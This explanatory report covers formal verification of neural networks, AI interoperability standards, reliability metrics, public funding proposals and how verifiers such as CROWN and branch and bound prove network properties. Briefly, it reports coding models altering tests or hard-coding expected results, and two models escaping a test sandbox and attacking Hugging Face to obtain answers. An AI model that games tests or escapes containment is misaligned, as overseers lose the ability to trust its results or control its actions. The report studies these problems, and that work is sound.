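# Interoperability standards and mathematical verification for reliable AI systems

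## What do formal verification and interoperability mean for AI?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Interoperability is the ability of separate systems to work together, whether they are programs that exchange files or countries whose rules have to be compatible. Advocates propose both as ways to make artificial intelligence more dependable. Both ideas are older than modern AI, and they are awkward to apply to it because so much of its behaviour comes from data rather than from a programmer.

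### A function fixed by learned numbers

Most current AI is based on neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers, mostly by multiplication and addition. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the products and another stored number called a bias, and applies a simple rule to the result. A very common rule, ReLU, changes negative results to zero and leaves the others alone.

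Engineers choose the number of layers and the rule, and training sets the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, when the model makes mistakes on its training examples, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections to improve its performance. Once training stops, the weights no longer change, so the function the model computes doesn't change either.

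The code of an image classifier multiplies tables of numbers, and the same code would serve a network that recognised tumours or road signs. It has no line about dogs. The information the network uses to recognise dogs is in its weights, which are set during training. A system whose behaviour comes from training on data is called a learned system.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a miniature example. Two networks have identical wiring, with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. Written out as a formula, one of them is

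ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

and a little algebra shows that it always returns the larger of its two inputs. The other has less tidy weights:

0.24 · ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84 · ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97 · ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

It is much less clear what this one computes. When Bollig tries a few inputs, it returns 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93.

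### Testing and proof

Given −5 and −3, the untidy network returns 0.07, which is far from −3. A tester who had only the three earlier results would probably conclude that this network also finds the larger number, with a small error. In the network's formula, the three ReLU units never produce a negative number, and their outputs are multiplied only by positive weights before 0.07 is added. This proves, without testing any inputs, that the output cannot fall below 0.07 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs.

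Real networks have far more inputs, which makes the gap between testing and proof enormous. The online guide *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* uses CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs, as an example. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. If each value can move up one step on its colour scale, move down one step or stay the same, the change is too slight to see. Provided no value starts at an end of its scale, this allows 3^3072 different images, a number 1,466 digits long. A billion tests would cover about one part in 10^1457 of them.

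Random testing still provides useful evidence. If a billion randomly drawn images all pass, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly three in a billion. That would be excellent for many purposes, but it still leaves room for about 10^1457 images that fail, and an attacker needs only one and will not search for it at random. This is a practical worry, because researchers found early on that imperceptible changes to pixels could flip the answers of even the most accurate networks (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*).

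A proof covers the whole set of nearby images at once, usually by calculating limits on the network's outputs that hold for every image in the set. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, identifies network verification as the only technique in its class that determines whether any input in a declared set can change a network's output. The result applies only to that set, so a proof about images near one photograph does not cover the next photograph.

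### Specifications, verifiers and certificates

Formal verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do and under which conditions. For neural networks, it usually consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs that must hold whenever the input condition does.

A well-known example is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which studied prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict", and the advice with the lowest score is chosen. One specification requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 whenever the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres) away and flies no faster than 60 feet per second, while the drone flies at 1,145 feet per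 second or more. A computer can work on this specification because none of it is open to interpretation.

One requirement for a chatbot is that its answers be helpful, but nobody has yet found a formula that holds for the helpful answers and fails for the rest. Bollig sees the same obstacle in an animal classifier. It is extremely hard to write down exactly when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who managed it would probably not need the neural network.

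Researchers therefore often prove a related property that they can specify formally. The most common choice is local robustness, which means that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a network cannot learn this property from data alone, because it concerns inputs that are not in the data. Local robustness also doesn't guarantee correct answers, since a classifier that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly robust.

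The program that does the work is a verifier. It takes a network and a specification and tries either to prove the specification or to find an input that breaks it, a counterexample. Two words describe how far to trust it:

- A verifier is **sound** if it never declares a false property proved.
- A verifier is **complete** if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it accepts.

A verifier that answers "unknown" to everything is sound but useless. Many practical verifiers give up some completeness for speed, so they sometimes fail to give an answer. Giving up soundness is worse, because a false "proved" looks exactly like a true one. The scoring of the field's annual contest reflects this. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown"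 earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

Katz and colleagues proved that their method was sound and complete, but the program that implements it may still have bugs or rounding errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) treats this as a danger for every such verifier and considers mature verifiers too complex to verify directly. Instead, a verifier can produce a certificate with its proof, which is evidence that a small, separate program can check.

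A counterexample hardly needs a certificate, since anyone can run the network on that input and check the output. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check. For such claims, *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) uses certificates that are lists of multipliers. Suppose a verifier reports that no number x satisfies both x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3. Rewriting the second condition as −x ≤ −3 and adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible. The certificate here is a multiplier of 1 for each inequality. A real certificate combines many more inequalities, but checking it still takes only exact arithmetic and doesn't require trusting the verifier that found the multipliers.

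### The model, the software around it, and what it produces

A headline about "verified AI" may refer to a learned model, the ordinary software around it, or something an AI produced. Public debate tends to conflate these, but a proof about one does not apply to the others.

The collision-avoidance example is a proof about a learned model, that is, about the function its weights define. Most of the difficulties specific to AI arise in proofs of this kind.

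Ordinary software consists of instructions written line by line, and people have been proving things about it for decades, but the work is slow. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) reports that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 22 person-years. CompCert, a compiler, took 6 person-years, and its proofs ran to 100,000 lines, eight times the length of the compiler. Even so, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that provably correct software is in everyday use in cryptography, operating-system kernels and compilers. Any AI product contains a great deal of ordinary software, and some of it is well worth verifying, such as the part that controls which files a model may open. But even a flawless operating system will pass on a bad steering command from a neural network unchanged.

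Formal verification can also be applied to what an AI produces, such as programs and mathematical proofs. For proofs, a language model proposes a proof and a conventional program such as Lean checks every step. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the model as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates", and reports that the leading models of late 2025 were markedly better at formal proof than earlier ones. Nobody has to trust the model, because if the checker accepts the proof, the theorem holds even if the model is unreliable. Each check covers only one output, so anything else the model writes has to be checked separately.

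A weak point in this arrangement is the specification, the statement being proved. A model that writes both the specification and the proof may prove something true but irrelevant, so *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* urges careful review and testing of specifications. There is reason for this concern, since *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* lists cases in which coding models changed the tests or hard-coded the expected results.

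### Two kinds of interoperability

Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, divide the subject into a technical and a regulatory half.

Technical interoperability is the ability of systems or tools to exchange data and use it with the same meaning. For example, all the tools in the verification contest read networks in one file format, ONNX, and specifications in another, VNN-LIB, so the organisers can run thirteen verifiers on the same problems and compare the results. Without the shared formats, each team would have to translate every problem itself, and two tools might disagree only because their translations differed.

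Regulatory interoperability means that the rules of different jurisdictions agree enough for evidence accepted in one to be used in another. In an example from Faveri and colleagues, several countries write the same standard into their regulations. A company that has shown it meets the standard in one country can then, at least in principle, use the same documents in the next. The researchers expect this to make trade easier, lower barriers for newcomers, and give international firms fewer chances to shop around for the mildest regulator.

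Neither kind has much to do with interpretability, a word easily confused with interoperability. Interpretability means understanding a model's inner workings, including which parts of a network respond to what and how they lead to an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still calls those workings poorly understood. Bollig's untidy network shows how the three ideas differ. Anyone could save it as an ONNX file that every tool in the contest can open, which makes it interoperable. The proof that its output never drops below 0.07 is a small piece of formal verification, but it is still hard to say in plain words what the network computes.

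### Reliability is more than average accuracy

Developers usually report an AI system's performance as average accuracy, the share of test tasks it gets right. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) consider this a measure of capability only. They call a system reliable only if it keeps doing its job for a definite length of time, under conditions its engineers have specified, and there is evidence that it does.

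Two AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, can both score 90% but differ in how predictably they fail. One might always succeed at nine tasks out of ten and always fail at the tenth, so its owner can avoid giving it that task. The other might have a one-in-ten chance of failing at any task, so its owner has to check everything it does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by defining an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate on that task over repeated runs. The first agent scores 1 on every task and the second scores 0.64.

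Consistency is one of four qualities that Rabanser and colleagues borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The others are robustness (the agent copes when a tool fails or a user rephrases a request), predictability (its stated confidence matches its results) and safety (here, only that the agent's failures do limited damage). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on simulated customer service and hardly at all on open-ended assistant tasks. The researchers acknowledge that two sets of tasks are a narrow basis for their findings.

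Where a specification exists, formal verification replaces an average with a proof about the worst case under stated conditions, which is the kind of evidence reliability engineers would most like to have. Pan and colleagues want engineers to retest the affected parts of a system whenever its model, prompt or tools change, because the old evidence may no longer apply. A proof about a network can also go out of date, because it holds only for one set of weights and retraining changes them.

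## Who wants more money spent on them, and for what?

In 2025 and 2026 a British research agency, a Washington think tank, a research centre in Montreal, several mathematicians and a former US official all called for more work on making AI dependable, but they disagree about what that work should be. Some want proofs about computer code. Others want new kinds of AI model or better tests of current ones, and the Montreal centre mainly wants different countries' rules to be compatible.

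### Britain moves £18 million from models to proof tools

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds high-risk research, started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. The programme aimed to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a framework that uses proofs to decide what the AI may do.

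Nora Ammann, the programme's director, explains in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA changed that plan because AI progressed faster than it had expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers came to look less likely. ARIA cancelled its work on fine-tuning AI models (training them further for a particular job) and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for writing and checking proofs.

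The new plan, dated May 2026, is for an open-source toolkit that lets many AI agents produce formally verified work at once. The agents search for proofs, a small trusted program checks them, and people work on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA has committed all the money for the toolkit but still has some to allocate for applications before the programme ends in late 2027.

The first application is cybersecurity. Ammann points to HACMS, an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which verified components such as the seL4 operating-system core withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. The work needed for such proofs has tended to scale badly with the size of the system, and ARIA is betting that AI will change this. Later applications might include power grids and medical devices. Some of those would contain neural networks, and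 the proof would then have to cover the network together with a backup controller and a runtime monitor, which watches the system as it operates and can block unsafe actions.

ARIA also needs a kind of technical interoperability, because engineers describe systems in many mathematical languages, such as differential equations for continuous change and state diagrams for software. ARIA's teams are looking for a common foundation that can express and combine these languages. Ammann also wants proofs to be portable, so that a regulator could rely on a supplier's proof.

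The revised programme is less risky, because verified software is worth having however AI develops, but it is also less ambitious about AI itself. The 2024 programme was meant to find out whether the most powerful models can do useful work behind a gatekeeper, and building verified software will not settle that question.

### A $1.5 billion request in Washington

ARIA stopped funding work on models because AI was progressing so fast. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, wants the US government to fund much more of it, arguing that models have become more capable without becoming reliable. The report, written for the New Lines Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, asks for $1.5 billion over five years for research on "neuro-symbolic" AI in settings where a failure could hurt people. A neuro-symbolic system joins a neural network to explicit rules or logic.

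Federal agencies would coordinate the spending, which would start at $200 million in the first year and average $325 million a year over the next four. A further $80 million to $100 million would pay for a research institute under the National Science Foundation (NSF), four to five times what such institutes usually get for their first five years. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US government's standards agency, would also bring researchers together to devise new measures of reliability.

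Carchidi wants performance guarantees, meaning that a system's outputs are accurate for their intended use and that the same input always gives the same output. Carchidi argues that nobody would accept air travel if one flight in five crashed. This is a demand for reliability, but not specifically for a mathematical proof of it.

One objection to funding neuro-symbolic AI is that it is unproven. Carchidi accepts that it could fail, but notes that neural networks also once seemed unlikely to succeed, and that the NSF was right to fund pioneers such as John Hopfield in the 1980s. This is a reasonable argument for funding some unproven research, but it does little to justify the amount proposed here, since plenty of other unlikely ideas from the 1980s failed.

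The report's own argument against isolating error-prone networks from the rest of a system raises a harder problem. Carchidi writes that if the system depends on the network's output, the network's errors threaten the whole system, and if it doesn't, the network adds little. The same seems true of a neuro-symbolic system whose rules work on whatever the network has recognised. DARPA already has a programme, CLARA, on combining machine learning with automated reasoning, so there is some existing work to build on.

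### The mathematicians' essays

The *TIME* essay *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?* (Shafto, Ono and Kominers, August 2026) calls for mathematical verification to become a national mission. The title suggests that the worry is about code, so the natural thing to verify is software, including software that AI writes.

Two of the three have a professional stake in the subject. Ken Ono is on leave from the University of Virginia and works for Axiom Math, a start-up whose tools translate informal mathematical proofs into the Lean language and check them. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), investors valued Axiom at $1.6 billion early in the year, and similar tools for checking AI-written code could be lucrative. Ono draws a salary and holds shares, although the magazine first reported that he had no equity and corrected this after he clarified. A national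 mission to verify code could enlarge the market Axiom hopes to sell to.

As a programme manager at DARPA, Patrick Shafto ran expMath, which funds AI for mathematical research. In slides for a February 2026 talk, Shafto (2026) presents programming as well suited to formal methods, but writes that in behavioural science it is "not totally clear what to formalize", because the theory is so limited.

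Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, focuses on AI models themselves. *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026) presents mathematics as a precise and rigorous way to understand the technology's foundations. A theory of how learned systems work would not itself prove that one of them meets a specification, although it might make such a proof easier.

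Tsimerman also has a stake. In August 2026, mathbabe's podcast announcement *AI Skeptics* described his decision to leave his professorship for OpenAI's safety team. Two weeks later, Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reported that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and would be its scientific director. The institute plans to bypass academic peer review to publish quickly.

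Another new non-profit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), takes cryptography as its model. Its founders want to define safety properties precisely and then invent mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before a system is deployed. They also count impossibility proofs as progress, because these show when a problem needs restating.

### Public tests and compatible rules

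Jake Taylor helped set up the US government's AI safety work at NIST in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) wants CAISI to publish standard tests for the most advanced models, including formal reasoning checks, in addition to the government's classified tests. He names no sum, but asks Congress to pay for government engineers who would work alongside the companies' own teams. He thinks the lack of such teams was the main mistake of 2023.

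He compares this to chip factories, which measure a silicon wafer at every step because a test at the end shows only that something went wrong. Federal agencies could add commercial pressure by requiring any AI system they buy to come with evidence of which constraints were checked, by what method and with how much uncertainty, much as they already do for cryptographic products.

Publishing the tests would also show attackers what to evade. Taylor replies that this question was settled long ago in cryptography, where the algorithms that protect federal systems are public. But a good cipher stays secure when its algorithm is public because the key is still secret. An AI test has no key, and developers can train a model on published questions. Taylor's plan would therefore need a supply of new questions, even if the methods were public.

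The Montreal report on interoperability, by Faveri and colleagues, comes from CEIMIA, a centre that supports international cooperation on AI. It cites datasets of more than 200 US state and federal AI laws and regulations and more than 1,400 AI-related standards. Firms no longer know which to follow, or whom to hire to check their compliance. The report recommends that governments build shared international standards into their rules and that developers use open software standards, and it sets out a five-year plan for the public sector. The plan includes certification, but certifying that a company follows a standard need not involve a mathematical proof.

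Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, paid for the report. One of its four authors heads AI policy at Armilla AI, a private company, and another is president of the GliaNet Alliance. They declare no conflicts of interest. Any company that sells in many countries, as Google does, would save money if the rules were more alike.

| Proposal | What the evidence would be about | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
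| Ammann, for ARIA | Software first, later control systems that may contain neural networks | Verification, with interoperable tools |
| Carchidi | Learned models joined to explicit rules | Guaranteed performance, by proof or otherwise |
| Shafto and colleagues | Code | Verification |
| Tsimerman | Learned systems in general | Mathematical understanding |
| Taylor | Learned models and what they produce | Public standard tests, with some formal checks |
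| Faveri and colleagues | Systems, standards and national rules | Interoperability |

### Can checking keep up with AI?

Ammann writes that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months, while the ability to check it has not kept pace. The supporting example is more modest. An AI model rewrote an existing 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Still, the amount of AI-written code is almost certainly growing faster than the number of people who can review it.

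But AI also speeds up checking. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes a start-up whose agents wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week for an estimated $135,000. Taylor cites ten open problems that an OpenAI model solved, with proofs that anyone can check in minutes. With a good specification, checking can keep up with AI-written work. But people still have to read the specification, and they read no faster than before, so ARIA is also paying for research on how people can review specifications written with AI.

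The gap is more worrying for AI models themselves, and proof is less of a remedy. Most of what a chatbot does has no formal specification, so searching for proofs faster doesn't help much. Taylor calls the widening gap "verification asymmetry", but he mostly proposes testing to close it. He writes that companies release new models about every six months and still do most of their evaluation at the end.

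The argument therefore gives good support to ARIA's work on software, but much less to government funding for proofs about large models.

### Would companies pay for it anyway?

A public good is something people can use without paying for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. Published research on making AI dependable fits the description well, because the company that pays for it shares the benefit with all its competitors.

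Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues for more public spending on this research in *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*. The title refers to a July 2026 incident in which two OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to get the test's answers. ARI argues that competition pushes AI companies to put capability first, and that the research is so difficult that even willing companies make slow progress. It cites the Human Genome Project as an example of public money creating something that later inventors could build on. It also argues that US government spending on biomedical research increased patenting without displacing private investment.

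The incident fits ARI's conclusion only loosely. ARI mentions reports that the agents shared vulnerabilities in both companies' systems. Those are flaws in ordinary software, and engineers can look for them, or prove that some kinds are absent, without knowing why the models attacked. ARI mainly wants research on understanding the models and making them behave, which might have prevented the attempt, whereas formal verification of the isolated environment might have stopped it from succeeding.

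Axiom's valuation counts against a broad version of the public-good argument, because it shows that investors are already funding formal verification. Physics Today lists Harmonic, Math Inc and Google DeepMind as developing similar tools. A company can charge for checking a customer's code much more easily than for a general theory of why neural networks fail, which anyone can use once it is published.

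So the argument is strongest for basic research and for shared tools that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. ARIA's toolkit is a shared tool of this kind, because work on it is open-source or permissively licensed by default. The argument is weakest for commercial code checking, even though the spread of unreviewed code is one of the main reasons people give for spending more. The argument also doesn't favour any one method, and ARI uses it to support interpretability, robustness and alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend).

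### Is it cheaper to agree early?

Part of the case for early interoperability standards is that they reduce the work of connecting systems. If ten systems each use their own format, connecting every pair takes 45 translations. With a common format it takes ten, one for each system. Adding an eleventh system takes ten more translations without the common format and one with it. The longer people wait to adopt a common format, the more products they build around separate ones, and the more it costs to change them.

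Laws can drift apart in the same way, and Faveri and colleagues want to deal with that before it gets worse.

Agreeing early can also lock in a bad choice. Faveri and colleagues acknowledge that copying existing rules makes things simpler but entrenches them. Ammann similarly fears that committing to a single mathematical language now would limit what ARIA's tools could later describe. ARIA is instead looking for a foundation general enough to hold many languages, a harder research problem, and the search may not succeed.

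Political change is another risk. In January 2025 the new Trump administration revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI and asked agencies to rescind what they had done under it. A country that had just matched its own rules to that order would have had to reconsider them. Faveri and colleagues expect the resulting changes in US state law to increase fragmentation at first but reduce it in the long run, which is a reason not to rush into matching US rules.

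Agreeing on a standard early seems most worthwhile where tools already do the same job, as the verifiers in the annual contest do, and much less so where nobody yet knows what a good standard would require.

### What American public money is for

DARPA's *AI Forge*, run with the NSF and CAISI, is the clearest guide to US priorities. It sets research challenges for university teams in three areas: in order, interpretability, control (making AI reliably do what people intend) and adversarial robustness (keeping it working under deliberate attack). These areas come from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. DARPA also consulted eight leading AI companies and more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. Like ARI, DARPA argues that private industry neglects these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit.

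Formal verification is part of two of the three areas rather than an area of its own. In the control area, DARPA asks for isolated, "provably secure-by-construction" environments for AI agents. In adversarial robustness, it asks for provably secure protocols that let groups of agents cooperate even when an attacker has taken over some of them. In both cases the proof would mainly concern the software and protocols around the models. The programme also aims for common standards and benchmarks, so it covers a little of everything in the table above.

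Congress seems to have similar preferences, judging by the bill that ARI wants it to pass. The U.S. Senate's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Hassan and Banks introduced that December, would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to run prize competitions in interpretability and adversarial robustness.

expMath supports mathematical proof more directly. UCLA, one of 13 university-based teams in that programme, won a $5 million contract to build an AI system for mathematical research that uses the proof assistants Lean and Isabelle. The proofs are of mathematics, although some of the tools may carry over to software. In *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026), DARPA has also sought proposals on how AI agents communicate.

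### A middling rank among experts

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate technical areas of AI reliability and security on two five-point scales. For importance, researchers judged whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of economic damage. For tractability, they judged whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey ranked the areas by multiplying their two average scores.

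Formal verification of AI systems ranked 54th of the 76 areas that received enough ratings. Its 11 raters gave it 3.82 for importance and 3.09 for tractability. It would have ranked 43rd on importance alone, so the modest budget in the tractability question only partly explains its low rank. The related area "verifiable and robust AI architectures" ranked 45th, and experts disagreed about it more than about any other area. Most of the top-ranked areas were tests for dangerous capabilities and research on AI agents.

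The survey doesn't clearly favour Washington's priorities either. Validating and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th, but the foundations of interpretability ranked 55th, just below formal verification, and robustness to small adversarial changes ranked 65th.

All these ranks are rough. Only 53 of the 515 researchers whom O'Brien and colleagues invited took part, and the top-ranked area's perfect score for importance came from three people. A gap of ten places could easily be chance. The experts answered between December 2024 and March 2025, before AI models became much better at formal proof. They rated proofs about AI systems, so their scores are a poor guide to ARIA's plan to verify ordinary software. The scores don't bear on the Montreal proposals either, because the survey deliberately left out governance.

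## How is a property of a neural network proved?

Most proofs about neural networks begin as a search for a counterexample among the inputs the specification covers. If the verifier shows that none exists, the specification holds.

The difficulty is that most of the network's ReLU units can switch between two states within the region. Each unit computes max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum it receives. A unit is active when z is positive and it outputs z, and inactive when z is negative and it outputs zero. If every unit stayed in one state over the whole region, the network would reduce to a single linear formula, and linear programming could quickly find the largest value of that formula under linear conditions.

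A network with two inputs and two units is enough to show how verifiers deal with this:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y ≤ 3.5 for all such inputs and, if possible, that y ≤ 2.5. Both claims are true, because y never exceeds 2, but the engineer doesn't know that yet.

A counterexample to the second claim would be a pair of inputs in the allowed range that gives y > 2.5. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) states the general question as whether any input in a given allowed set produces an output in a given undesired set. Many verifiers answer SAT (satisfiable) for yes and UNSAT for no. These labels are easy to misread, since SAT means that the property fails and UNSAT means that it holds.

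Local robustness takes the same form. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract every other class's score from the score of the class the network originally chose. The network is robust if every difference is positive for all inputs within the stated distance, so a counterexample is an input within that distance that makes any difference zero or negative.

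### Interval propagation

The simplest method works out the range of each unit from the ranges in the previous layer. To find the largest possible z, it takes the highest value of every input with a positive weight and the lowest value of every input with a negative weight. The smallest z comes from the opposite choices.

In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLU, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2, so y lies between 0 and 4. This range is correct but too loose to prove either claim.

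The bound is loose because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1. The intervals give the range of each unit but do not capture that both units depend on x₂. These errors grow from layer to layer, and *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* describes plain intervals as unusable for networks of 20 or more layers.

Cutting the input region into pieces tightens the bound. If x₂ lies between 0 and 1, then h₂ can be at most 1, and the intervals give y ≤ 3. The other half gives the same bound with h₁ and h₂ swapped, so two pieces are enough to prove y ≤ 3.5. Four slices of width 0.5 prove y ≤ 2.5. Slices of width w give y ≤ 2 + w, which gets arbitrarily close to the true maximum but never reaches it. This works well with two inputs, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 inputs to a CIFAR-10 classifier would produce 2^3072 pieces.

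### Linear relaxation

A better method keeps a formula for each unit in place of a bare range. The graph of ReLU bends at zero, so the method traps it between two straight lines. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Putting this in for both units gives

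y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The new bound proves y ≤ 3.5, though it still doesn't prove y ≤ 2.5.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which applies this idea to networks of any depth. CROWN starts at the output and replaces the units with lines, one layer at a time, until only the inputs are left. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line wherever the unit's effective weight is positive and the lower line wherever it is negative. It needs l and u for every unit beforehand, so it bounds the earlier layers first. The last step requires no search, because the maximum of a linear formula over a box of inputs is its value at the centre plus the half-width of the box times the sum of the absolute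 coefficients. In the example, that is 2 + 1 × (1 + 0) = 3.

The lower line also affects the bound. An earlier method called Fast-Lin gives both lines the same slope. For the units in the example, its lower line is z/2, which drops to −1 at z = −2 even though a ReLU is never negative. The resulting lower bound is y ≥ x₁, or −1 at worst. CROWN can use a flat line at zero instead, which gives the exact bound y ≥ 0. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, choosing the slope separately for each unit let them certify robustness over distances up to 26% larger. CROWN also handles curved functions such as tanh.

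The remaining error in the upper bound occurs at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where each unit outputs 1 but its upper line gives 1.5, so the total is 3 when it should be 2. No choice of lines for the separate units can fix this. *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* explains that the triangle between the upper line and the ReLU graph is already the tightest convex shape around a single unit. Some methods therefore treat several units together. In the example, the joint constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 holds over the whole square of inputs and gives the exact maximum of 2. The computation needed to find such constraints rises steeply with the number of units in the group.

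### Branch and bound

The other way to remove the error is to split each unit into its active and inactive cases. Within each case, the network is linear.

| h₁ | h₂ | y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2, and both claims are proved.

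Checking every case is impractical for a large network, so most modern verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases only when necessary. According to Ren and colleagues, the procedure first runs a fast approximate method, such as linear relaxation, on the whole problem. If the bound isn't good enough, it splits the problem in two, with a chosen unit active in one subproblem and inactive in the other, and runs the fast method on each. It continues until it has proved every subproblem or found a counterexample.

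For y ≤ 3.5, the first bound of 3 is enough and nothing needs splitting. For y ≤ 2.5, the verifier might split h₁ first:

- **h₁ inactive.** Now y = h₂, which is at most 2. This branch is finished, and the state of h₂ doesn't matter.
- **h₁ active.** Now y = x₁ + x₂ + h₂, and the upper line for h₂ gives a bound of 3, which is still too high. Splitting h₂ as well leaves 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂, both at most 2.

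That leaves three final cases instead of the four in the full table. With hundreds of units, closing a branch early can eliminate an enormous number of cases, because it removes every combination of the units below it.

α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier, combines branch and bound with CROWN-style lines and adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten the bound. Because it readjusts them after every split, a split can occasionally make the bound worse. Ren and colleagues tested five networks and found that, on four of them, more than 97% of the paths from the original problem to a final case had no split that worsened the bound. On the fifth, the figure was 72%. Since splits rarely make the bound worse, they tried splitting several units at once and then searching back for the point at which the proof first succeeds. This cut the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

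### Solvers

An engineer can also translate the network and the specification into equations and inequalities and give them to a general solver. Mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers, needs one on-off switch for each unit. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give an encoding that looks like this for h₁:

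x₁ + x₂ = h₁ − s₁, with h₁ ≥ 0 and s₁ ≥ 0

h₁ ≤ 2(1 − d₁) and s₁ ≤ 2d₁, where d₁ is 0 or 1

If d₁ = 0, s₁ must be zero and h₁ equals x₁ + x₂, so the unit is active. If d₁ = 1, h₁ must be zero and the unit is inactive. The 2s come from the interval bounds, so the encoding works only if every unit has finite bounds.

Such solvers usually start by letting the switches take fractional values, which turns the problem into ordinary linear programming. With a fractional switch, h₁ ≤ x₁ + x₂ + 2d₁ and h₁ ≤ 2 − 2d₁. Adding these inequalities and halving the result gives h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2, which is the upper line from linear relaxation. So the solver also starts with a bound of 3 and then branches on the switches.

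Reluplex, the method Katz and colleagues used on the aircraft networks, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programming. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function, and repairs the violations one by one. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times, so it sometimes finds an answer without splitting any units.

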